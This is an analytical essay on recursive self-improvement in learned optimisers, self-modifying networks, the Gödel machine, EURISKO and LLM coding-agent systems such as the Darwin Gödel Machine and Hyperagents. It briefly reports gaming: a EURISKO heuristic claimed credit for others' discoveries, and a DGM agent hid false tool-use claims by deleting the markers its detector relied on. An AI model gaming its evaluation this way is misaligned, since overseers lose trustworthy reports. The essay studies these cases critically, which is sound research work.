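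A learned optimiser is a small neural network, so in principle another learned optimiser could train it. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reports doing this from scratch and compares it to a self-hosting compiler, which is written in the language it compiles. Only the first version of such a compiler needs a different compiler. In that experiment, however, the optimiser doing the training was no longer changing, and a hand-designed optimiser had trained it.

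Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, trained learned optimisers without a hand-designed optimiser at any stage. They started with ten learned optimisers with random weights and randomly assigned them to train one another. At first the optimisers either diverged or learned slowly, as one would expect when none had yet been trained. After some days they matched Adam, the standard hand-designed rule, run with one step size for every task. They later beat Adam with its step size tuned separately for each task. The run took ten days on 500,000 processor cores, or about 120 million core-hours.

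In this system, a rule can help to produce itself, contrary to the premise that none does. A better optimiser trained other optimisers better, and these could then train the first.

But population-based training, not the learned optimisers, determined which of them survived. In this method, from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), weaker members of a group copy stronger ones and then vary some of their settings. About every three hours, Metz and colleagues' program picked two optimisers at random, tested them on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights. It also kept the optimiser that had been training the winner, so a good trainer could spread through the group. Half the time the program then swapped in a different trainer at random, and one time in ten it changed the number of training steps to run before computing slopes, choosing between 200, 300, 400 and 800. These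 numbers stayed fixed, as did the tasks, the design of the small networks and the way of computing slopes.

The feedback loop's contribution is harder to determine. Metz and colleagues point to training curves that steepen as the optimisers improve, but curves can steepen without self-training. Kirsch and colleagues' in-context learners also improved suddenly after a long plateau, although an ordinary outer optimiser trained them throughout. A control population with the same selection procedure and computing budget, but trained only by Adam, would have made the experiment more convincing. The results also cover only the tasks used in training, so they don't show whether the self-trained optimisers work on new ones.

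### Networks that rewrite their own weights

In an ordinary network, activations change with every input, but only an outside update rule changes the weights. Schmidhuber's self-referential network of 1993 could change its own weights. As Kirsch and Schmidhuber describe it, every weight had an address, and the network used some of its outputs to select an address and either read the weight stored there or write a new value. The network also received its errors or rewards as inputs, so it could base the changes on them.

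Writing one weight at a time is slow, and a network can't simply output all of its new weights at once. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 weights but produces only 100 numbers. Later designs solve this with an outer product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in another, so that two lists of 100 give all 10,000 changes. Ren and colleagues list the self-referential weight matrix of Irie and others (2022) among the modern versions. In the form that Kirsch and Schmidhuber use, adapted from Irie's work, a single matrix $W$ turns each input $x$ into four things: an answer $y$, a key $k$, a query $q$ and a step size $\eta$. Leaving out the functions that keep the values within bounds, the matrix then changes by

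$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,(Wq - Wk) \otimes k$$

where $\otimes$ is the outer product. The update moves the matrix's response to $k$ towards its present response to $q$. Since $k$, $q$ and $\eta$ all come from $W$, each change to $W$ also alters how $W$ will change next time.

For example, suppose there is a single input, $x = 1$, and the weights that produce $y$, $k$, $q$ and $\eta$ are 2, 0.5, 1 and 0.4. The formula multiplies every weight by $1 + \eta(q-k)k = 1.1$, so they become 2.2, 0.55, 1.1 and 0.44. Applying the formula again with the same input multiplies them by about 1.13. The second change is proportionally larger because the first increased the weights that produce $k$, $q$ and $\eta$, which determine the size of each change.

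However, the formula does not ensure that the changes are useful, and in this example the weights grow. Whether a self-referential matrix learns anything depends on its starting values, which an outer optimisation loop has to find in the 1993 and 2022 designs. The network then controls its own weights while it runs, but the formula for the update stays fixed.

Google researchers made a broader claim in 2025 under the name Nested Learning. They describe a network and its optimiser as nested learning problems that update at different rates, and they built a language model called Hope, part of which learns to modify itself. In their experiments, Hope did better than transformers and several other designs on language modelling and common-sense questions. These results are evidence that the architecture is good, but they do not show that the outer level has gone, because gradient descent still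 sets Hope's initial weights, and its designers chose the levels and how often each updates.

### Giving better versions more running time

Kirsch and Schmidhuber's 2022 method, fitness monotonic execution, tries to do without the outside optimiser. It starts from a self-referential network with random weights and repeats three operations:

1. Pick one version of the network from a stored collection, with better odds for versions that have earned more reward per step.
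2. Run it for a set number of steps, during which it acts on the task and rewrites its own weights.
3. Add the rewritten version to the collection.

To limit storage, the program sorts recent versions into groups by performance and picks from the better groups exponentially more often. Only the network changes its own weights, so any weight it couldn't reach would keep its random starting value. The method therefore requires a fully self-referential network, even though a network with enough memory can imitate one.

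Kirsch and Schmidhuber compared the method with hill climbing, which uses the same selection but replaces the self-modifications with random noise. In the first task, one of two levers always gave a reward and the other never did. Both methods solved it, and the self-modifying network needed about 40 rounds. When the researchers swapped the levers at random intervals, the network learned to switch if it received its reward as an input. On the harder task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying network improved faster than hill climbing and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps.

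They read the faster progress on the pole task as a sign that selection had favoured networks that were good at modifying themselves. That may be right, but the comparison can't confirm it, because changes made by outer products are structured differently from random noise. They might suit the pole task better from the first round, even if the networks never got better at modifying themselves. A direct test would take the self-modification weights from an early version and a late one, give both the same untrained behaviour, and compare how fast they improved.

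The rule for sharing out running time stays fixed, along with the reward and the design of the network. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether the rule counts as a very small outer optimiser. Like one, it uses reward to decide which changes last, but it doesn't determine what the changes should be. In his later thesis, Kirsch explains that he wanted a simple rule because a full evolutionary algorithm at that level would build in assumptions that the system could never undo. He also reports that the system settles on a fixed solution instead of continuing to improve, which he attributes to the simplicity of the tasks. He suggests that the network could also control its own design, since self-modifications don't need gradients and could add or remove neurons.

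### Undoing changes that did not pay

The success-story algorithm, which Schmidhuber and others developed in the 1990s, keeps a single version of a program and judges its changes by what happens afterwards. The program can modify itself, including the part that makes modifications. At certain checkpoints, the algorithm looks back over the changes still in force. If $R(t)$ is the total reward up to the present time $t$, and the surviving changes date from times $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_n$, it requires

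$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(v_n)}{t-v_n}$$

The rate of reward since each surviving change must be higher than the rate since the change before it. If the condition fails, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again.

Suppose a program changed itself at time 40, when it had earned 20 points, and again at time 70, when it had 41. If it has 65 points at time 100, it has averaged 0.65 points per unit of time over its whole life, 0.75 since the first change and 0.80 since the second, and the algorithm keeps both changes. If it has only 59 points, the averages are 0.59, 0.65 and 0.60. The algorithm then keeps the first change but undoes the second, because the average since the second change is lower than the average since the first, even though it is slightly higher than the lifetime average.

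Each rate is measured from the time of the change to the present, so it includes the effects of everything that came later. A change that does nothing for current behaviour but leads to better changes afterwards will eventually get credit for them. Ren and colleagues therefore describe the algorithm as enforcing a long-term acceleration of reward. It is one of the few methods whose acceptance test takes into account, at least indirectly, whether the system is getting better at improving itself.

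However, a useless change can pass the test by luck, for example if it is made at time 70 and the environment happens to become easier at that moment. Later checkpoints may catch the mistake, but no second copy of the program ever runs without the change for comparison. Kirsch and Schmidhuber add that the algorithm follows one history at a time, which slows exploration and makes poor use of parallel hardware.

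The inequality, the record of past changes and the source of reward all stay fixed, so the program can't pass the test by weakening it.

### The Gödel machine

The methods above make a change and then see whether it pays. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof beforehand. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards and the machine's own starting code, together with the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. As it searches, it writes candidate rewrites of the machine and tries to prove of one of them that

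$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep running the present program})$$

where the utility $u$ is the expected total of future rewards. Once it has a proof, the machine runs the rewrite. This may replace any of the code, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side includes the value of any later rewrites the present program would find if it kept running. Suppose a machine has ten hours left and earns 100 points an hour. A rewrite would earn 120 points an hour, but it takes an hour to install and deletes the proof searcher to save space. Switching would bring 1,080 points, against 1,000 for carrying on unchanged. But the present program would also keep searching. Suppose that in an hour it would find another rewrite, which earns 150 points an hour and also takes an hour to install. Keeping the present program would then bring 100 points in the first hour, none in the second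 and 1,200 in the last eight. The total of 1,300 is more than 1,080, so the condition fails and the machine should not switch.

This feature gives the machine its optimality theorem. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for its proof searcher to find an alternative. The proof is short because the condition already states that switching beats keeping the present program, and keeping it includes every later rewrite it might find. The feature also addresses the regress. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that proving one such condition collapses all the higher levels into one. No further rule is needed to assess how the machine searches, since a better way of searching is just another rewrite with its own effect on $u$.

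The theorem guarantees only that a rewrite will be better by the machine's own calculation, which is only as good as the utility function and axioms it relies on. For example, a rewrite might add a term in $x^2$ to the program that fits $a + bx$ to the toy problem. If the axioms give straight lines and parabolas equal probability in advance, a few hundred pairs would allow a proof that the rewrite lowers the expected error. If the axioms treat the curve as certainly straight, the machine will never find the rewrite worthwhile, whatever the data. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a proof exists or limit how long finding one will take, so it holds even for a machine that never rewrites anything.

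In principle, the Gödel machine can eventually rewrite any part of its code, but not its hardware. It must use its original utility function and axioms to judge the first rewrite, and it can replace them only if it proves, by their own standard, that doing so is beneficial. A designer's mistake in the axioms could therefore survive every later rewrite.

### Proofs that are too costly, missing or impossible

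Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and the most obvious reason is the amount of computation needed to find proofs. An unguided search has to try proofs more or less blindly. If the shortest program that produces the needed proof is 100 bits long, there are about $10^{30}$ candidates of that length. Kirsch adds that such proofs are especially hard to find when the system is a neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions of weights with no individual meaning.

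The standard reply is correct that the machine can rewrite its proof searcher to make it faster, and that the condition already accounts for time lost to searching. But the original searcher still has to find the proof for the first such rewrite. Until the searcher finds a proof, the machine can do useful work by running any existing learner as its problem-solving program, though all the improvement then comes from that learner, whose update rule is fixed.

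Another objection is based on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some good rewrites may therefore be unprovable, and the machine will not make them however much computing power it has. Its defenders can reply that the machine needs to prove only that a rewrite is better on average, given its axioms about probability, and not that it will succeed. This helps with ordinary uncertainty about the world, but not when the axioms are too weak to imply anything about, say, whether a network would benefit from another layer. I suspect that weak axioms would block far more rewrites than incompleteness does.

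Löb's theorem raises a problem that is specific to self-modification. It concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Write $\Box P$ for the statement that the system has a proof of $P$. Then for any system that includes enough arithmetic,

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then it also proves } P$$

A consistent system never proves $0 = 1$, so by Löb's theorem it can't prove "if this system proves $0 = 1$, then $0 = 1$" either. Therefore no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

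The rewrites that would make the Gödel machine better at improving itself are the hardest for it to justify. Suppose a rewrite contains a faster proof searcher with the same axioms. Most of the benefit would come from later rewrites that the new searcher will find. To count these as benefits, the machine apparently has to prove that any rewrite its successor proves to be good really is good. Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this, because the claim is a general statement about the truth of its own proofs.

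The theorem doesn't block every rewrite. A machine could prove directly that a new sorting routine gives the same output in less time, without relying on any future proofs. It could also approve a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But each successor in a long line would have to be weaker than the last. Alternatively, the designer could add an axiom stating that the original system is reliable. The enlarged system can prove the original reliable, but it can't prove its own reliability without another axiom, so the regress continues with unproved axioms in place of unlearned rules.

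These objections reduce the number of rewrites to which the optimality theorem applies, perhaps to very few. They don't refute the theorem, which is only that proven rewrites are good ones. Most later systems have dropped the proof requirement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tests its rewrites on programming tasks, so Löb's theorem doesn't limit it, but its rewrites are no longer guaranteed to be good.

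### Is self-reference a threshold?

Zhang and colleagues argue that self-reference separates self-improvement that can continue from self-improvement that dwindles. They start from John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that machines usually build things simpler than themselves, while living things produce offspring at least as complex as themselves. He suggested that a machine above a critical level of complexity can do the same, and he designed one on paper. It has a constructor that builds whatever a set of instructions describes, a copier that duplicates instructions, and a controller that runs the other two. Given instructions for the whole machine, the controller has the copier duplicate them, has the constructor build a new machine from one copy, and then attaches the other copy to the new machine.

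Software can refer to itself in the same way. A quine is a program that prints its own source code, using one part as data and another as instructions for printing the data twice. Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, generalises this. For any procedure $f$ that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of another, there is a program $e$ such that

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

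which means that running $e$ has the same result as running $f(e)$. In effect, a program can be written as if it had its own source code to hand.

Zhang and colleagues choose $f$ so that the resulting program simulates its own code for up to $T$ steps, scores the result with an evaluator $V$ and uses a procedure $M$ to produce a modified version. The modified version then does the same, and so on. They call this ability to self-simulate introspection. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure. They also prove that such a program can reach any other program, including one with a different $V$ and $M$, through a series of modifications, and that it is equivalent to a Gödel machine in a certain sense.

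The paper contains two versions of the threshold claim. In the informal version, systems above the threshold achieve lasting improvement, with real gains in every round. Yampolskiy's optimising compiler, whose gains stop after a few passes, is a counterexample, at least if introspection means access to one's own code and the ability to run it. Kleene's theorem also makes this kind of self-reference available in every general-purpose programming language, so lasting improvement would be easy to achieve if self-reference were enough.

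In the formal version, Zhang and colleagues claim only that introspection is necessary. They say it doesn't guarantee better performance, which also depends on the evaluator, the objective and the way modifications arise. This is more plausible, but the systems in this section give it little support. Metz and colleagues' optimisers improved their own training with no description of themselves, since each one treated the next one's weights just as numbers to adjust. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's networks changed how they modified themselves without simulating anything. A defender could answer that neither system was autonomous, because each depended on a fixed selection rule outside it, and that neither kept improving indefinitely. But no system with introspection has kept improving indefinitely either, and the conjecture can't be tested until one does.

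The evidence from language models does not single out self-reference as the missing element either. Zhang and colleagues cite loops in which models revise their own answers but stop improving after a few rounds, and they judge that present models have only a partial form of introspection. But they also describe model collapse, in which models trained on their own output lose variety with each generation, and note that this would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. Weak evaluators could also explain the plateaus. Models often make their reasoning worse when they revise it without outside feedback, and full access to their own weights would not enable them to identify the right answers.

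The ability to reach any program through some series of modifications is also a weak property, since a program that made random edits could have it too. The difficulty is in choosing the modifications, and the paper's own results on this are discouraging. Kleene's theorem needs a procedure that always finishes, so the self-simulation has to stop after a limited number of steps and misses any benefit that appears later. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given modification is an improvement. Even a program with complete knowledge of its own code would therefore have to rely on an evaluator that is sometimes wrong or sometimes gives no answer.

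## Programs that rewrite the programs that improve them

Gradient descent could not add an $x^2$ term to the toy problem's formula, $a + bx$, but a program that searches over code can, because the formula is part of the text it edits. The program still needs a way to propose edits and a test for accepting them. Some code-editing systems keep both fixed, while others can also edit parts of them.

### Where code search fits

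Genetic programming, which John Koza popularised around 1990, breeds programs the way a genetic algorithm breeds settings. It treats each program as a tree. The tree for $x(x+1)$ has a multiplication at the top, with $x$ on one branch and $x+1$ on the other. Crossover cuts a branch from each of two programs and swaps them, and mutation replaces a branch with a random one. The search scores the resulting programs and gives the better ones more offspring.

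Suppose the population for the toy problem includes $x(x+1)$, with an error of 0.433, and $x - 0.3$, with an error of 0.923. If crossover swaps the branch $x+1$ in the first program with the $x$ in the second, the children are $x \cdot x$ and $(x+1) - 0.3$. The first child is the true curve, so its error is the noise floor of 0.1. The second has an error of 0.657.

Code search is not a parametric method, because it can change the form of the model. It isn't "non-parametric" in the statistical sense either, because a program grows only when a longer version scores well, not as data arrive. If the evolved program contains a training rule, as in AutoML-Zero, the search is an outer loop and the whole arrangement is meta-learning. The class therefore depends on what the evolved program does. In standard genetic programming, that program never includes the rules for crossover, mutation and selection.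 Schmidhuber proposed evolving these operators as well in his 1987 thesis, and in Lee Spector's later "autoconstructive evolution" each program contains the code that produces its own offspring. Selection still came from outside the evolving programs.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models in place of random mutation. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then draws earlier versions from a database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt for Google's Gemini models, which propose edits. It scores each edited program and stores the promising ones. It can also evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts. In tests on two mathematical problems, results got worse when Google DeepMind removed any one of five components: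 the evolutionary loop, the background information in the prompts, the evolving instructions, the ability to edit whole files or the larger language model.

One of its tasks was to improve a program used in Gemini's own training, much of which is spent multiplying large matrices. The program was a rule for cutting those matrices into blocks that suit the chip. Google DeepMind reported that the evolved rule made the operation 23 per cent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. If "23 per cent faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the operation takes about 19 per cent less time, so it must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that any rule for it could have saved.

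Chen and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as a system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the feedback is real, but it only makes the next model cheaper to train and doesn't improve the edits it proposes. A developer could spend the saving on a slightly larger model, which might propose better edits. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that the feedback takes months. People still write the scoring functions, choose the tasks and maintain the search program.

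### EURISKO and its author

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, from around 1980, could edit its own search rules long before language models existed. It grew out of his earlier program AM, which looked for mathematical concepts by following about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to try a two-input operation with the same input twice, which turns addition into doubling. AM rediscovered prime numbers, but then found less and less of interest. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit the concepts AM had reached, and that a successor would have to find new heuristics as well as new concepts.

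EURISKO stored each heuristic as a record with labelled slots for its conditions, actions, creator and numerical worth. Concepts had the same format, so a heuristic that could edit concepts could also edit heuristics, including itself. EURISKO used heuristics with higher worth more readily, and a heuristic gained worth by contributing to good discoveries.

One new heuristic soon reached nearly the highest possible worth, but Lenat found that it had contributed nothing. It searched for valuable discoveries made by other heuristics and added its name as a creator. He responded by preventing the heuristics from changing some of the program's code.

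EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat entered its fleets in the national tournament in 1981 and 1982 and won both times, although the organisers had changed the rules in between. He had gone through EURISKO's results after every 12 hours or so of computing, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and added that neither could have won alone.

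Sceptics think even this estimate may give the program too much credit. A person who prunes every 12 hours is acting as the evaluator, and an expert evaluator can get good results from even a poor generator. Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna had argued in 1984 that Lenat's published account of AM did not match what the program did. In the program's favour, Lenat knew little about the game, and the winning designs exploited loopholes that experienced players had missed. The 60/40 split can't settle the matter because it is one man's impression. It would have helped to run the program once with nobody pruning and once with Lenat pruning the output of heuristics that could not change.

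### An improver applied to itself

In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and others published in 2023, the procedure that edits programs is itself a short program, called an improver. The improver $I$ receives a program $s$, a function $u$ that scores programs, and access to a language model $M$, and returns a new version of $s$. The first improver asked the model for several rewrites and returned the one with the highest score.

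STOP scores an improver by how good its products are, averaged over a set of tasks:

$$\tilde u(I) = \mathbb{E}_{(u,s)}\big[\,u\big(I(u, s, M)\big)\,\big]$$

An improver is itself a program with a score, so it can be its own input:

$$I_{t+1} = I_t(\tilde u,\, I_t,\, M)$$

The current improver produces the next one, which then does the same. The language model, the tasks and the formula for $\tilde u$ stay fixed.

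With GPT-4 as the model, the rewritten improvers used genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and other search methods that GPT-4's training data would have included. Zelikman and colleagues then gave the first improver and a later one the same starting solutions to problems not used in the rewriting. On a problem of satisfying logical formulas, the first improver's solutions scored 21 per cent and the later one's scored 75 per cent. On a problem of assigning facilities to locations, the scores were 20.6 and 22.1 per cent.

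This is direct evidence of a better improver, but the result depends on the model. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* classifies STOP's result as mixed because self-improvement helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, an open model. An improver that relies on a weak model can make its own code worse, which leaves it less able to repair the damage.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM, 2025) replaces the original Gödel machine's proof with a benchmark test. The DGM starts with one coding agent, a language model plus the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the DGM picks a parent from its archive of agents. The parent edits a copy of its own code, and the DGM tests this child on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works. Even a low-scoring child can stay, because its descendants may score higher.

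Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Two reduced versions scored lower than the full system. In one, the first agent made all the edits, so later agents never used their improvements to edit code. The other had no archive and always continued from the newest agent.

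*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out a fixed step in the DGM, which Jenny Zhang also led. Before a parent edits its code, a language model follows a hand-written prompt to study one failed attempt and propose a single improvement. The agent carries out the proposal but can't change how the DGM produces it. The prompt also includes the benchmark's private tests for the failed problem. Although the model is told to propose a general improvement, it could still tailor the proposal to those tests.

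The choice of parents, the benchmark and the language model are fixed too. Fixing the evaluator prevents an agent from rewriting its own score, but the evaluator still relies on what the agent reports. In one experiment, the researchers used the DGM to try to stop agents from claiming to have run tools when they hadn't. Like EURISKO's heuristic, one agent got credit without doing the work. It achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector used to find such claims.

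### Why a rising score is not enough

The DGM's case for recursive improvement is that editing an agent is a programming task, so a better programmer should be a better editor. That is plausible, but a rising score doesn't establish it. Write $g(s, I)$ for the average gain when improver $I$ works on system $s$ with a given budget. The improver has got better if

$$g(s, I_{\text{later}}) > g(s, I_{\text{earlier}})$$

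for the same $s$. A normal run never makes this comparison, because by the time the later improver exists, the system has changed as well.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* gives an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If a run uses an early improver on A and a later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally capable. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a system's gains shrink as it nears the highest possible score, even if the improver is getting better. More rounds of the same run don't correct these mistakes, since each new system again comes with its own improver.

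A comparison with a fixed improver, like the DGM's reduced version, shows whether letting the improver change over a whole run helps. But the two runs soon reach different systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the improver's effect. A swap test measures that effect more directly by starting an earlier and a later improver from identical copies of one system with the same budget. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds that both improvers should be frozen before the final comparison and that the later one should produce a gain. Otherwise, the later improver could win merely by doing less damage.

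### An agent's own score and its descendants' scores

The DGM and a similar system called SICA use guidance that relies on an agent's own benchmark score. While developing the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) in 2025, researchers at KAUST found that the correlation between this guidance and the success of the agent's descendants was below 0.5 on both SWE-bench and Polyglot, which suggests that better programmers are not always better editors. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains that SICA requires the agent that makes the edits to be the one the benchmark tests, so it depends on the link between programming and editing skill even more directly than the DGM does.

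HGM instead scores an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 problems and its descendants have solved 8 of 40, while agent B has solved 4 of 10 and its descendants 26 of 40. A search guided by individual scores ranks A higher. HGM pools the results, giving 14 out of 50 for A and 30 out of 50 for B, so it ranks B higher. A clade with few results might be better than its pooled score suggests, so HGM uses Thompson sampling to choose which clade to expand. It draws a random plausible success rate for each clade, with a wider spread where there are fewer results, and expands the clade with the highest draw. HGM's pooled estimates had a correlation above 0.6 with descendants' success on both benchmarks.

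HGM leaves the same parts editable as the DGM and differs only in the fixed search around them. On a 60-problem subset of SWE-bench, its best agent scored 56.7 per cent, compared with 53.3 for the DGM's and 50 for SICA's, and HGM used fewer processor hours than the DGM. Its lead over the DGM is only two problems, so the saving in computation is the stronger result. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a proof that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew the true value of every clade, which HGM only estimates, could simulate the original Gödel machine.

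The finding weakens the DGM's argument but does not refute it. A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 means that better programmers tend to have better descendants, but the score is a poor guide to which agent to develop. A clade's success rate does not isolate editing ability either, because an agent that starts with good code passes it on, and its descendants may score well even if it is a mediocre editor.

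Zhang and colleagues address this in *Hyperagents* with a measure that subtracts the ancestor's own score:

$$G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m} 0.6^{\,k_d}\,(\alpha_d - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the agent's score, $m$ is the number of its descendants, and $\alpha_d$ is the score of descendant $d$, which comes $k_d$ generations later. More distant descendants count for less. An agent that scores 0.30, with children at 0.40 and 0.30 and a grandchild at 0.55, has a growth score of 0.05. An agent that scores 0.50, with children at 0.52 and 0.50 and a grandchild at 0.55, has a growth score of 0.01. HGM's measure would rank the second agent higher because its clade solves more problems overall.

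### Hyperagents

Outside programming, the link between doing a task and editing code is weaker still. Getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at changing its own program. Zhang and colleagues therefore put two agents into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits both the task agent and itself. They call the combination a hyperagent. It replaces the DGM's coding agent, and they remove the DGM's fixed instruction step. The first meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

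The hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of calls it makes to a language model. It can't change the language model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or the choice of parents. For that choice, the system gives each agent a weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - \alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

where $\alpha$ is its score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores and $n$ is its number of working children. If $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is 0.35, an agent with a score of 0.38 and four children has a weight of 0.11. An agent with a score of 0.30 and no children has a weight of 0.38, so the system is over three times as likely to pick it.

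On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, roughly as much as the DGM. Zhang and colleagues then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions that teach a simulated four-legged robot to move. The robot had to walk forward during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, a goal that rewards jumping. The table gives the median test score over five runs of each version.

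| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Initial meta agent makes every edit | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| DGM designed for programming | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM with instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system did significantly better than every version except the DGM with adapted instructions, so it roughly matched what people achieved by rewriting the fixed step for each task.

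The zeros exaggerate the difference, though. The initial agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the language model couldn't judge papers. A program that guessed in the right format would score about 0.5 if half the papers had been accepted. Much of the rise to 0.710 could therefore come from one early repair that the initial meta agent usually failed to make. That repair takes editing skill, but a narrower skill than a reader might infer from the table.

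### Moving an improver to a new task

Zhang and colleagues' best evidence comes from grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a third task that the earlier runs had not included. They selected one evolved hyperagent by growth score from each of the five runs on papers and robots, then froze its meta agent and gave that agent 50 rounds to improve the task agent. The best resulting graders had a median accuracy of 0.630, compared with zero for the initial hyperagent. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM, transferred in the same way, also gained nothing.

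This experiment moved the task agent and the meta agent together, so the benefit could in principle have come from a better starting point. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, which covers papers up to 17 October 2026, excluded the experiment from its list of proper swap tests for that reason. A version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November tests the two agents separately. Moving only the evolved meta agent, with the initial task agent as the starting point, gave a median gain of 0.620. Moving only the task agent gave 0.100, and moving neither gave zero.

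The individual runs are more convincing than the medians. The five runs with an evolved meta agent and the initial task agent gained between 0.55 and 0.66, while the largest gain with both initial agents was 0.13. Both conditions used the same starting code and the same number of rounds, so the evolved meta agent was clearly better at making improvements on this task.

Two reservations remain. The starting grader also scored zero because of its output format, so the test again gives a lot of credit for fixing the format. The comparison also matches the number of rounds but not the computing used in them. An evolved meta agent can call the language model more often within a round, up to a time limit. The evolved meta agents had also added records of past scores and a memory for lessons, which probably increase the computing used in each round. Zhang and colleagues leave a comparison with matched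 computing to future work.

The advantage also shrank in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents that started from the evolved versions reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier experience helped the system improve faster at first, but there is little sign that it raised the final score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gains are harder to make at higher scores, and say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

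### Opening more of the machinery

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the newest hyperagent rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially picked them at random. In all five runs, the system soon wrote a version of upper confidence bound selection, a standard method that adds a bonus for options with few trials. The average test score was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant. The language model's training data surely included upper confidence bounds, so the experiment shows that the system can apply a known method to its own search, not that it can find a new one.

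Other groups have worked on different parts of the improvement process. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that its predecessors improved the archive and the choice of agents but neglected the edit, which usually draws on one agent's failure at one task. Its agents compare how related agents perform across several tasks before they change anything. Dream-RSI instead improves its exploration policy by replaying past searches and leaves the coding agent unchanged, according to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools during a task, according to Ren and colleagues.

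The Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets the evaluator evolve along with the agents, checking each replacement evaluator against fixed reference labels. Its success still depends partly on which graders score it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* notes that the panel that scored its mathematical proofs included the system's own evolved grader. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03, about the same as a human-designed one at 4.08.

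MetaRSI, described in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, September 2026), modifies the widest range of its own parts. It divides improvement among three operators, each of which can change only one thing. The first produces training data from the system's own attempts, the second edits the scaffold, and the third trains the model. One level up, an agent decides the order in which the operators run and rewrites how each of them diagnoses failures and proposes changes. At the top, another agent revises the scheduling policy after each cycle. The same language model plays every role, so the gains do not come from a stronger model.

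The evaluator is isolated from all three operators. As Tan and colleagues describe the levels, nothing rewrites the top agent's procedure either. MetaRSI is therefore closer in structure to a stack of optimisers with a fixed top level, even though it can change more kinds of things than a hyperagent can. A hyperagent can edit the code that makes its edits, but it can't change the model's weights.

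### Running two improvers from the same start

MetaRSI's swap test gives the clearest figures. Tan and colleagues improved one copy of a released system with the original improver and another copy with the version that MetaRSI had revised. Both improvers had the same budget, and the results were measured on test data that neither had seen. The original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. This single comparison shows that one revision helped, but not that a second would help as much.

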